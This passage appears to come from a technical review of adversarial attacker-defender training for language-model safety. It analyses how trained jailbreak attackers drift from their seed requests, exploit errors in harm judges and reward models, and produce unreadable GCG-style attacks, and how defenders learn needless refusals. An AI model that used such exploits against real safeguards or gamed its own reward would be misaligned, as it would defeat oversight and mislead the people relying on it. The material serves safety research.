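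These judges measure different things, and their scores are averaged, so an answer that fully satisfies one and fails the other earns half the reward. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the moderation API rarely flagged harmless answers but missed much of the harm. If it did the same here, averaging would have halved the reward for many of the other judge's false alarms, but also for many real successes.

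Judges that measure the same thing can correct each other only where their errors differ. The table returns to the earlier example, in which the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and the defender initially fails on 1% of prompts. It shows what share of the attacker's reward would be false after training if a second judge with the same error rates were added. The example still assumes that real attacks always work and that, relative to a prompt that earns nothing, training makes a prompt that always earns the full reward 100 times more likely and one that earns half 10 times more likely.

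| The two judges' false alarms | One judge | Average of both | Reward only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Half in common | 66% | 52% | 50% |
| Identical | 66% | 66% | 66% |

Before training, averaging the two judges' scores doesn't reduce the total false reward, because it doubles the number of false alarms and halves the reward for each. It helps during training because a prompt that fools only one judge earns less than a real attack, so the attacker learns it more slowly. Prompts that fool both judges still earn the full reward.

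The same applies to the votes in TriPlay-RL. If three models each mislabel 10% of answers, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 10% of the time when they all make the same errors. Models that share a base model or training data are more likely to share errors, so a vote among three versions of one guard classifier may be little more accurate than a single version.

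High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are accurate either, because they may make the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues rescored their 100 exchanges with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which matched 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. To check for shared mistakes, people would have to label answers on which the judges agree, preferably from late in training, when the attacker has had time to find such mistakes.

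Requiring agreement also lets more harmful answers go unpenalised. If each judge independently misses 10% of harmful answers, both catch only 81%, and the defender goes unpenalised for the other 19%. Penalising the defender when either judge objects would leave only 1% unpenalised, but would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to almost 4%. With separate rewards, developers could use both rules, rewarding the attacker only when the judges agree and penalising the defender when either one objects. Opposed rewards don't allow this, because every point the defender loses for a false alarm goes to the attacker.

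## Keeping attacks faithful to the original request

The attacker has to disguise its seed request, and any rewriting can change the request's meaning. A better judge of answers doesn't prevent this semantic drift, which can go in either direction. A harmful seed may become a milder question that the defender rightly answers, or a benign seed may become a harmful request that the defender rightly refuses.

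### What drift does to the defender's reward

The damage from drift depends on whether a request is judged harmful based on the rewritten prompt, as in Self-RedTeam, or the seed, as in MAGIC. The table applies both rules to the same drifted prompts, using MAGIC's reward sizes.

| Drift | Defender's answer | Reward, label from the rewrite | Reward, label from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed becomes a mild question | Answers helpfully | 1.5 | 0.5 |
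| Harmful seed becomes a mild question | Refuses | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign seed becomes a harmful request | Refuses | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign seed becomes a harmful request | Deflects | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign seed becomes a harmful request | Answers harmfully | −1.5 | −0.5 |

When the label comes from the rewrite, the defender earns the most by helping with the mild question and refusing the harmful request. When the label comes from the seed, it earns more by refusing the mild question than by helping with it. It also earns more by deflecting the harmful request than by refusing it, although a harmful answer still earns the least.

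The defender's input doesn't show which prompts have drifted, so training favors whichever response earns more on average. Suppose a fraction $h$ of the mild questions on some subject came from harmful seeds. Under MAGIC's rule, answering them earns an average of $1.5 - h$ and refusing them earns $0.5 + h$, so refusing earns more once $h$ exceeds one half. Such a high fraction is unlikely for everyday questions, which come mostly from benign seeds, but more likely for mild questions about dangerous subjects if few benign seeds cover them.

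Labelling the rewrite avoids this problem, but drift still changes the mix of harmful and benign prompts. If the attacker turned every benign seed into a harmful request, the defender could refuse everything without losing reward. Liu and colleagues limit this effect by giving the attacker only half of the seeds and sending the rest to the defender unchanged. In the worst case, a quarter of the defender's prompts would still be benign.

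Using the seed's label also has an advantage, because disguising the request can't change the label. AdvGame uses this label, but only after checking that the rewrite still matches the seed.

### When a bonus is too small

Self-RedTeam uses a faithfulness term to discourage drift from the original request, but this term is only one part of a summed reward, so a large enough gain in the other parts can outweigh it.

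Take a benign seed, with all reward sizes set to 1. If the attacker keeps the request benign, it earns 2 when the defender needlessly refuses and 0 when the defender answers. If it turns the seed into a harmful request, it earns 2 for a harmful answer and −2 for a refusal. Let $p$ be the chance that the harmful request succeeds and $q$ the chance that the benign one draws a refusal, and ignore deflections. Drift then earns more on average when

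$$4p - 2 > 2q, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

Against a defender that rarely refuses benign prompts, drift increases the attacker's reward when harmful requests succeed more than half the time. The four safety-trained models that Liu and colleagues started from failed on between 67.5% and 86.6% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts, so an attacker facing one of them could well exceed that rate. If the defender is also training, the success rate $p$ falls as it improves and drift stops helping the attacker, but against a frozen defender drift can keep helping.

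This may explain a result from Liu and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker's success rate stayed high, but they report "a marked drop in revision faithfulness (~60%)". They conclude that the attacker relied on unfaithful rewrites instead of finding a broader range of attacks.

Their wording could mean that faithfulness fell either to about 60% or by about 60%. A fall to 60% is more plausible if this run used the reward above, because half of the attacker's seeds were harmful and it would have had nothing to gain by making those benign. An attacker that kept all the harmful seeds harmful and turned four out of five benign seeds into harmful requests would be 60% faithful.

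Even that figure may overstate how many prompts kept their seed's request, because the faithfulness term compares only classes. Liu and colleagues found that this attacker kept writing variants of a request for a disinformation campaign, whatever the seed. When the seed was harmful, such a prompt counted as faithful. The defender can still learn from it, since the request is harmful and the judge can label it correctly, but gets no practice on the seed's subject.

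A larger bonus would remove the incentive to change class. If the faithfulness term has size $k$ and the other terms stay at 1, drift increases the expected reward only when $p > (q+k)/2$. At $k = 2$ this is impossible, because $p$ can't exceed 1. The main ablations in the paper don't vary this term, so they don't show how much it contributes.

MAGIC has no faithfulness term, and its use of the seed's label strengthens the incentive to drift. Excluding the format bonus, a benign seed that stays benign earns the attacker −1.5 if the defender answers and −0.5 if it refuses. If the attacker turns the same seed into a harmful request, it earns −0.5 for a refusal and 0.5 for a harmful answer. Unless the defender deflects, drifting earns the attacker at least as much as staying faithful could. Wen and colleagues' initial training on example rewrites should make the attacker faithful at first, but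 the reward then encourages it to drift.

### A veto on unfaithful prompts

Paulus and colleagues use a veto, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh. In AdvGame, a language model first decides whether each of the attacker's two prompts is faithful to the meaning of the seed. Write $y_A$ and $y_A'$ for the prompts. The probability that the first one wins is

$$P(y_A \succ y_A') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if only } y_A \text{ is faithful,} \\ 0 & \text{if only } y_A' \text{ is faithful,} \\ 0.5 & \text{if neither is,} \\ \text{set by the answers} & \text{if both are.} \end{cases}$$

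A faithful prompt that fails completely therefore beats an unfaithful one that elicits a harmful answer. The veto also protects the defender. The judge treats the defender's two answers to an unfaithful prompt as tied, since the seed no longer indicates which answer should win.

The drawback is that many comparisons don't measure how well an attack works. Suppose each prompt independently has a 40% chance of being unfaithful. In 48% of pairs only one prompt is faithful, so faithfulness alone decides the winner, and in 16% neither is. Only the remaining 36% compare the strength of two attacks. If training lowers the chance of an unfaithful prompt to 10%, that share rises to 81%.

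AdvGame's ablations all keep the veto, so how much it contributes to the defender's low attack success rates is unknown.

### A threshold before the answer

Both the bonus and the veto leave the defender to answer prompts that have already drifted. EvoSafety, the system in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, checks the prompt first. Its attacker targets a frozen model, protected by a small defence model that writes a safety prefix for each prompt. With $s$ for the seed and $y_D$ for the frozen model's answer, the attacker's reward is

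$$R_A = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{sim}(y_A, s) > \tau\,] \cdot R_{\text{judge}}(s, y_D).$$

The first factor is 1 if the similarity between the prompt and the seed exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The second is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A prompt below the threshold gets a reward of 0 regardless of the answer, so the frozen model doesn't need to answer it. According to the paper, earlier methods compared the answer with the seed instead, so they had to generate answers to prompts that had already drifted.

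In the run described earlier, the attacker trained on the judge's score alone and its prompts lost the intent of their seeds, which is the evidence that a check was needed.

How well the threshold works depends on how similarity is measured. A common method is to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. Texts on the same subject tend to get similar embeddings even when they ask for different things. For example, Self-RedTeam's example seeds include requests for a program that deletes government files and one that reads public government files. These requests share most of their wording but belong to different classes. A threshold loose enough to allow a thorough disguise might also allow one request to be changed into the other.

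A copy of the seed has the highest possible similarity. EvoSafety rewards a copy only if the plain request gets a harmful answer, and it gives no extra reward for similarity beyond the threshold $\tau$. If the reward grew with similarity, the attacker could fall back on copying whenever its disguises failed.

### Multiplying the scores

*CHASE* and *Learning to Attack and Defend* measure faithfulness mainly from the answer. If the answer gives what the seed asked for, the prompt in between can take any form. CHASE's attacker reward is

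$$R_A = \text{StrongREJECT score} \times \text{intent}.$$

A judge compares the answer with the seed and returns an intent score from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 0.9 for being specific and convincing but has nothing to do with the seed, its intent score is 0. Multiplying the two scores gives a reward of 0, while averaging them would give a reward of 0.45.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* scores the answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the seed's intent ($a$), how harmful its content is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack score is

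$$A = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

The table compares this with a plain average of the three scores, divided by 10 to give the same scale.

| Answer to a harmful seed | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ | Attack score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, detailed and on target | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Harmful and detailed, but off topic | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Harmless, detailed answer to a milder question | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
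| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication removes the reward for the off-topic answer, but the milder question still earns 0.30. This is partly because $c$ and $d$ are added, so a harmless answer can score well by being detailed.

Partial credit for drifted prompts matters most against a strong defender, because when every faithful attack fails, GRPO reinforces a partly drifted prompt as strongly as it would a real success. Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for one seed. The defender refuses three faithful ones and answers a fourth, milder one, which earns 0.30. GRPO gives the milder prompt an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. A full success worth 0.70 would also have received +1.7, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

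*Learning to Attack and Defend* also scores the prompt, which helps keep attacks faithful to the seed request. The prompt score is $f(k+h)/200$, where $f$ is the rating for faithfulness to the seed, $k$ for following the assigned attack strategy and $h$ for coherence. Copying the seed would earn the maximum $f$ but probably a low $k$. An unfaithful prompt scores close to zero however coherent it is.

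However, the method adds this score to the attack score rather than multiplying the two. It first normalises each score within its group, then gives the attack score a weight of 1 and the prompt score a weight of 0.5. In the example, if the three refused prompts have a prompt score of 0.80 and the milder one has 0.48, the milder prompt's normalised prompt score is −1.7. Adding half of that to its normalised attack score gives a total of about +0.9. The update still reinforces the milder prompt, but half as strongly. Equal weights would have cancelled its advantage exactly.

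Multiplication also affects what the defender learns. On harmful seeds, the defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* earns $1 - A$. It gets 0.70 for answering the milder question and 1 for refusing it, so it still learns some needless refusal from drift. When the answer is entirely off topic, $A$ is 0 and the defender earns 1. That reward is appropriate if the question was harmless, but if the attacker drifted to a different harmful request, the defender earns as much for a harmful answer as for a refusal. Self-RedTeam would penalise that answer, because its judge scores harm separately from relevance.

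CHASE's defender has a different problem, because it earns 0 for complying with a rewrite and at least 0.55 for refusing one, even if the rewrite is harmless. CHASE trains it only on rewrites that succeeded as attacks, so the multiplied reward has to keep harmless questions out of the defender's training data.

Neither paper's main ablations test multiplication directly. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its full method with a version that takes a weighted sum of the scores without normalising them separately, but both versions multiply $a$ by $c+d$. With the weighted sum, the defender's ASR rose from 21.8% to 30.4% on WildJailbreak and from 4.9% to 5.9% on HarmBench. These are averages over three runs, which varied widely on WildJailbreak, with standard deviations of 5.4 and 14.9 points.

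CHASE's ablation replaced its attacker's rewrites with prompts from PAIR. The resulting defender reduced the mean StrongREJECT score by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original. This supports using the CHASE attacker, but it doesn't separate the effect of the multiplied reward from the other differences between CHASE and PAIR. Testing the paper's claim that multiplication "eliminates" drift would require training the same attacker with added scores.

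There is better evidence that the attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* kept to the original requests. Training raised the 7B attacker's single-turn ASR against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench from 29.0% to 69.5%. The classifier that measured this checks whether an answer carries out the requested behaviour, so an attacker that had drifted to other requests would have scored badly.

### Disguise that looks like drift

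An attack prompt can look unlike its seed because it is well disguised or because it has drifted from the original request. Any check on the prompt will therefore reject some well-disguised attacks, which are the most useful ones for training the defender.

Suppose a disguised prompt in Self-RedTeam draws out a harmful answer, but the judge labels only the answer as harmful, not the prompt. With all reward sizes at 1, the attacker receives 0, the same as for an attack that the defender refuses. It would have received 4 if the judge had also labelled the prompt as harmful. Half of that difference comes from the faithfulness term and half from the refusal term.

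Simple rules can also keep attacks faithful to the original request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* sets the prompt score to zero when the prompt contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, since these often mean that the attacker has answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack. An attack that uses a numbered list for a legitimate reason also gets a prompt score of zero.

Checking the answer avoids this, because an answer that fulfils the seed must contain the requested content. But a refusal doesn't show whether the prompt was faithful. In CHASE, faithful and unfaithful prompts both earn 0 when the defender refuses, so the attacker learns nothing about faithfulness from these failures.

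Faithfulness judges also make mistakes, and the attacker can learn to exploit those mistakes as it does with a judge of harm. For example, a prompt might keep the seed's subject and vocabulary but ask for something easier. AdvGame uses the same language model, with different instructions, to judge faithfulness and to compare answers, so the two judgments may share some errors.

Of these papers, only CHASE describes comparing its faithfulness judge with human raters. Three of its authors rated 100 pairs of prompts and answers from 0, for an explicit refusal, to 5, for an answer that fulfils every part of the request. The judge's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.841 and differed from it by 0.169 on average. If that error is on the reward's scale of 0 to 1, it equals almost one point on the raters' scale. The raters agreed with each other moderately to substantially, with Cohen's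 kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) between 0.467 and 0.702.

The prompts in this comparison came from a public dataset, and the answers were a mix of model outputs, human-written responses and synthetic examples. The comparison therefore tests whether the judge can assess how fully an answer meets a request, but not whether it detects when a trained attacker has replaced the request with an easier one.

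## KL penalties and unreadable text

Faithfulness checks limit what an attacker can ask for, but a faithful prompt can still be barely readable. Most systems rely on the KL penalty to keep text natural, because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that rarely writes gibberish. The penalty's effect depends on the coefficient $\beta$, the scale of the reward and the kind of text the reference model tends to produce.

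### What the penalty does to the optimum

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trained model gives to an output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's probability, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The optimum has the same form as the earlier formula for the best attacker, now with the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

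$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\beta).$$

To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

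Now compare an exploit $e$ with an honest attack $h$. The constant $Z$ cancels, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(e)}{\pi^*(h)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(e)-r(h)}{\beta}\right).$$

The penalty therefore puts a price on the exploit without forbidding it. Suppose the exploit earns 1 more than the honest attack but is a billion times less likely under the reference model. If these are the only two choices, the optimum looks like this:

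| $\beta$ | Gain in the exploit's odds | Exploit's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.06 | 17 million | 1.7% |
| 0.048 | 1.1 billion | about half |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | almost 100% |

The exploit is still rare at $\beta = 0.06$ but dominates at $\beta = 0.04$, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ in large steps could go straight from a harmless setting to a degenerate one.

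The same arithmetic shows why the penalty can stop gibberish. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the penalty adds up over them. If each token in a 20-token string is 100 times less likely than the matching token in a readable prompt, the two differ in log-probability by $20 \times \log 100$, or about 92. To offset that difference, the string's reward must be 9.2 higher at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.92 higher at $\beta = 0.01$.

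Training may never reach the optimum. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, and a run that samples a million outputs would almost certainly not produce one with a probability of one in a billion. The model is more likely to find an exploit when partial versions of it earn partial rewards, because the model can then approach it in small steps.

### Why 0.1 and 0.01 are not comparable

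The strength of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward as well as on $\beta$. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. AdvGame uses $\beta = 0.1$ and Self-RedTeam uses 0.01, but AdvGame's penalty is not necessarily ten times stronger.

Self-RedTeam adds up explicit rewards. If all four reward sizes are 1, a successful attack on a harmful seed earns the attacker 4 more than an attack the defender refuses. At $\beta = 0.01$, that difference multiplies the odds of the successful prompt relative to the refused one by $e^{400}$.

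AdvGame's main versions only record which output won, so Paulus and colleagues infer the reward from the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the difference between two outputs' rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If $P$ is the probability that the exploit beats the honest attack, its odds grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of winning are raised to the tenth power. An exploit that wins 60% of comparisons becomes 58 times more likely relative to the honest attack. One that wins 89% gains a factor of about a billion, enough to cancel the handicap in the earlier example. One that wins every time has an infinite implicit reward, which no value of $\beta$ can restrain. AdvGame's penalty therefore becomes less effective against an exploit as the judge prefers it more consistently.

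The same value of $\beta$ also means different things within AdvGame, whose GRPO version keeps it at 0.1 but uses explicit scores of up to 10. A fairer comparison between systems would measure how far each trained model moved from its reference model on the same prompts.

### Keeping the attacker readable

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained attackers at several KL penalty strengths. Attackers with a weaker penalty elicited offensive replies more often, but their prompts were less varied.

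In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off with a small GPT-2 attacker that extended film reviews to make another GPT-2 model write toxic text. None of the KL penalty strengths they tried gave both high success and high variety. They point out that a strong penalty makes the attacker imitate the reference model, which may be bad at red-teaming.

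Their own method uses $\beta = 0.001$ with a toxicity reward between 0 and 1, so the penalty hardly limits the optimum. It also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being unpredictable. With a weight of $\lambda$ on this bonus, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\lambda}\right).$$

Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which makes the exponent on the reference probability 1/11. If a prompt is a billion times less likely than another under the reference model, the reference term makes it only about 6.6 times less likely under the optimal policy. The optimal policy therefore keeps almost none of the reference model's bias toward natural language.

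In their experiments on instruction-following models, Hong and colleagues therefore penalise gibberish separately. They use a public classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt is gibberish, and subtract this probability from the reward. The classifier counts random characters, strings of unrelated words and ungrammatical sentences as gibberish. Since the toxicity score is at most 1, a prompt with a gibberish probability of 1 can't earn more than 0 from the two terms together, which is less than a readable prompt earns for even a mildly toxic answer.

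All the methods they trained easily learned to satisfy this classifier. But the classifier is another judge, and text it accepts may still be an odd test of the defender. Hong and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes wrote unfinished sentences to Dolly, a model that tended to continue a text even when it should have followed an instruction. Such prompts expose a different weakness from a tendency to carry out harmful requests.

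In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of attacks, which is how surprising the text is to a language model (a fully predictable text scores 1). The base model's perplexity was 8.62 on attacks from an attacker trained against a fixed defender and 24.74 on those from self-play. Liu and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of novel strategies, and they support this with a separate classification in which the self-play attacker used a wider range of tactics. Clumsy or garbled text would also raise perplexity, so the figure is weak evidence of novelty without the classification.

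Those perplexities differ by about 1.05 per token in log-probability. If the reference model gave the prompts about the same perplexities as the base model did, a 100-token prompt at the higher perplexity would incur an extra penalty of roughly 1.05 at $\beta = 0.01$. The reward for a successful attack would more than offset this, so the penalty would still allow such prompts.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains ten small LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B, one for each style of attack, and omits the KL penalty "for efficiency". The prompts stayed fluent without the penalty. When the attack style was chosen at random, their average perplexity under Mistral-7B was 2.45 before reinforcement learning and 2.65 after it.

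The reward probably explains much of this result. An adapter earns 1 whenever Llama Guard labels its prompt unsafe, and the target model takes no part in training. A readable harmful prompt already earns the maximum, so gibberish can't earn more. The adapters also trained for only one epoch (a single pass through the data). An attacker that trains for longer against an adapting defender may find garbled prompts that work better than readable ones, and *Red-Bandit* doesn't test that case.

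Ziakas and colleagues also report perplexities between 1.85 and 3.50 in their main comparison, far below those of most rival methods. They computed these figures with their own trained model, which would assign high probability to its own prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of readability. The ablation above is more informative because it uses the same model to score the prompts from before and after training.

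### What the penalty preserves in the defender

The defender's reward does not measure most of what makes an answer good. The KL penalty helps because, when two answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

That also preserves the reference model's faults wherever the judge overlooks them. Suppose the reference model answers a disguised prompt harmfully 86% of the time and deflects it otherwise. With AdvGame's implicit reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal defender depends on how reliably the judge prefers the deflection:

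| How often the judge prefers the deflection | Harmful answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 0.01% |

If the judge scores the two answers equally, training leaves the weakness unchanged. In theory, a fairly small preference for the better answer is enough to remove most of the weakness, so at this strength the penalty mainly preserves faults that barely affect the judge's score.

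In practice, the penalty doesn't preserve everything either. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the game reward alone, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. But a version without hidden reasoning had a win rate of 37.7%, so the new reasoning format may have caused more of the drop than a weak penalty did.

Refusing can be a cheap way for the defender to gain reward. If the reference model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, a defender that always refuses it, in the reference model's usual words, has a KL divergence of

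$$\log\frac{1}{p}$$

on that prompt. For $p = 1\%$ this is 4.6, which costs 0.46 in reward at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.046 at $\beta = 0.01$. The length of the answer that the defender gives up makes no difference.

Learning a new way to answer can incur a much larger KL penalty. If a careful deflection of 200 tokens diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.1 per token, the total divergence is 20, which reduces the reward by 2 at $\beta = 0.1$. A refusal incurs a small penalty because it is short and formulaic, so the reference model can predict most of it after the first few words. A deflection that the reference model already gives fairly often would also incur a small penalty, but many models have been trained more to refuse than to deflect.

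On ordinary benign prompts, the KL penalty instead discourages refusal. If the reference model refuses such a prompt one time in a million, the penalty for always refusing it is 1.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.14 at $\beta = 0.01$. At the lower value, preventing needless refusals depends mostly on the rest of the reward.

### Why AdvGame's equilibrium is unique

The KL penalty breaks ties between strategies, which is why Paulus and colleagues can claim a unique equilibrium for AdvGame. Without the penalty, very different defenders can earn the same reward, as the oracle and the blanket refuser do against an attacker that sends only harmful prompts. The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the defender's divergence from $\pi^*$ from its reward, so each prompt has exactly one best distribution of answers.

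The attacker's strategy affects how often the defender sees each prompt, but not the best way to answer it. Once the best defender is fixed, the attacker has one best distribution of prompts for each seed, by the same argument. This distribution gives some probability to every faithful prompt that the attacker's reference model could write, so the defender has to answer all of those prompts well, including rare ones.

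This game is idealised because each player can set the probability of every output separately. In a neural network, changing the weights affects many outputs at once, and training may stop before it reaches the equilibrium. The argument also assumes that the defender has access to the seed, which it doesn't have in deployment.

A unique equilibrium can still be unsafe. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is positive for any finite reward, so every harmful answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability. The penalty therefore rules out a strict guarantee like Theorem 1, and the most it allows is a guarantee that unsafe answers are rare. The equilibrium also depends on $\beta$, and if the penalty is strong enough, both players hardly change from their starting models.

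### Averaging the weights

AdvGame generates its training text with models whose weights are running averages of recent weights. This averaging is different from a KL penalty, though the two are easy to confuse because both steady training. Paulus and colleagues also keep the averaged models as the final attacker and defender.

The DPO version became much less safe when the current weights generated the text instead. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own latest outputs may overfit to recent changes and become unstable.

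For GRPO the effect reverses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentages, according to which weights generated the training text.

| Test | DPO, current | DPO, averaged | GRPO, current | GRPO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial, ASR | 19.9 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 33.6 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial, ASR | 49.5 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 55.6 |
| DAN, ASR | 25.0 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 63.7 |
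| Arena-Hard | 60.6 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 56.4 |
| IFBench | 27.3 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 32.6 |

With averaged weights, the GRPO defender did worse than the untrained model on HarmBench (31.6%) and much worse on DAN (36.3%). Its usefulness scores improved, perhaps because it had learned less from the safety training. The reversal probably occurred because DPO can learn from pairs of outputs written by another model, whereas GRPO works best on outputs from the model it is updating.

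A KL penalty changes the objective to pull the model towards a fixed reference throughout training. Averaging changes which model writes the examples, and the average itself moves as training proceeds. If each step keeps 95% of the old average, the starting weights contribute only 0.6% after 100 steps, so the model can drift any distance if it drifts slowly. Both DPO runs in the table used the same $\beta$, so the penalty alone didn't prevent the poor result when the current weights wrote the examples.

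The amount of averaging is unclear. Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means that each step keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the new weights. Their printed formula does the reverse, so the average would hardly lag behind the current model. They report that other rates made little difference in a small initial search.

### Over-optimisation within the penalty

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves but doesn't make it move in a better direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. As the language models moved away from their starting point, the score used in training kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and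 eventually fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and further training makes the model worse.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the training score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score there. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings, and they trained against a fixed reward model with no opponent. In attacker-defender training, the relation between distance and true performance can also shift as the other player changes.

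The finding matters most for exploits in ordinary language. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the RoBERTa classifier scored fluent refusals as toxic, and a safety-trained model writes such refusals all the time. An attacker can elicit them without producing strange text, so the KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of exploit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence can offer no protection if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A model can then raise its average reward by giving a little probability to outputs with enormous mistaken rewards. Suppose it moves 1% of its probability to an output that had a probability of one in a billion, which produces a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the judge mistakenly gives that output a reward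 of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10 while the other 99% of outputs stay as they were.

Most judges in attacker-defender training can't make errors of that size, because they return labels or scores on a fixed scale. If the highest reward is 1, the same move raises the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues also tested several open reward models and found no sign of heavy tails. Their warning applies mainly to rewards without an upper limit. Bounded rewards can still be exploited in ordinary ways, as in the first example, where the exploit earned only 1 more than an honest attack.

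DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse as they move too far from the reference model, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. Those experiments used fixed datasets, while AdvGame generates new pairs throughout training.

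Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of AdvGame with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which optimises the probability of winning directly. Since a probability can't exceed 1, an output that always wins no longer has an infinite reward. The IPO defender was about as safe as the DPO one. Both had an ASR of 4.7% on HarmBench, while IPO had 7.8% on WildJailbreak and 13.0% on DAN, compared with 8.5% and 10.3% for DPO. Either the DPO run stopped before over-optimisation became serious, or these tests didn't detect it.

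### What readable attacks leave out

Keeping the attacker's prompts readable also limits the attacks the defender trains against. Paulus and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the search within human-readable text, which makes training more tractable. They accept this limit and claim robustness only against attacks in natural language.

The drawback appears in the results for attacks that adapt to each defender. The table gives success rates (%) on HarmBench requests for PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, and for GCG, which often produces unreadable strings.

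| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame with DPO | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame with IPO | 8.4 | 9.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame with DPO | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

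Training on readable attacks gives some protection against GCG. On Qwen, the DPO version cut GCG's success rate by 59%, compared with 84% for PAIR. But GCG still succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, and AdvGame lost the large advantage over Self-RedTeam that it had on readable attacks. The two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute Self-RedTeam's results against GCG to its smaller $\beta$.

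For unreadable attacks, Paulus and colleagues point to perplexity filters, which reject prompts whose tokens are too improbable under a language model. They don't test one alongside their defender. Such a filter can catch many GCG strings but may also reject harmless prompts that contain code or an uncommon language. If it averages perplexity over the whole prompt, it may miss a short unreadable string inside a long ordinary text.

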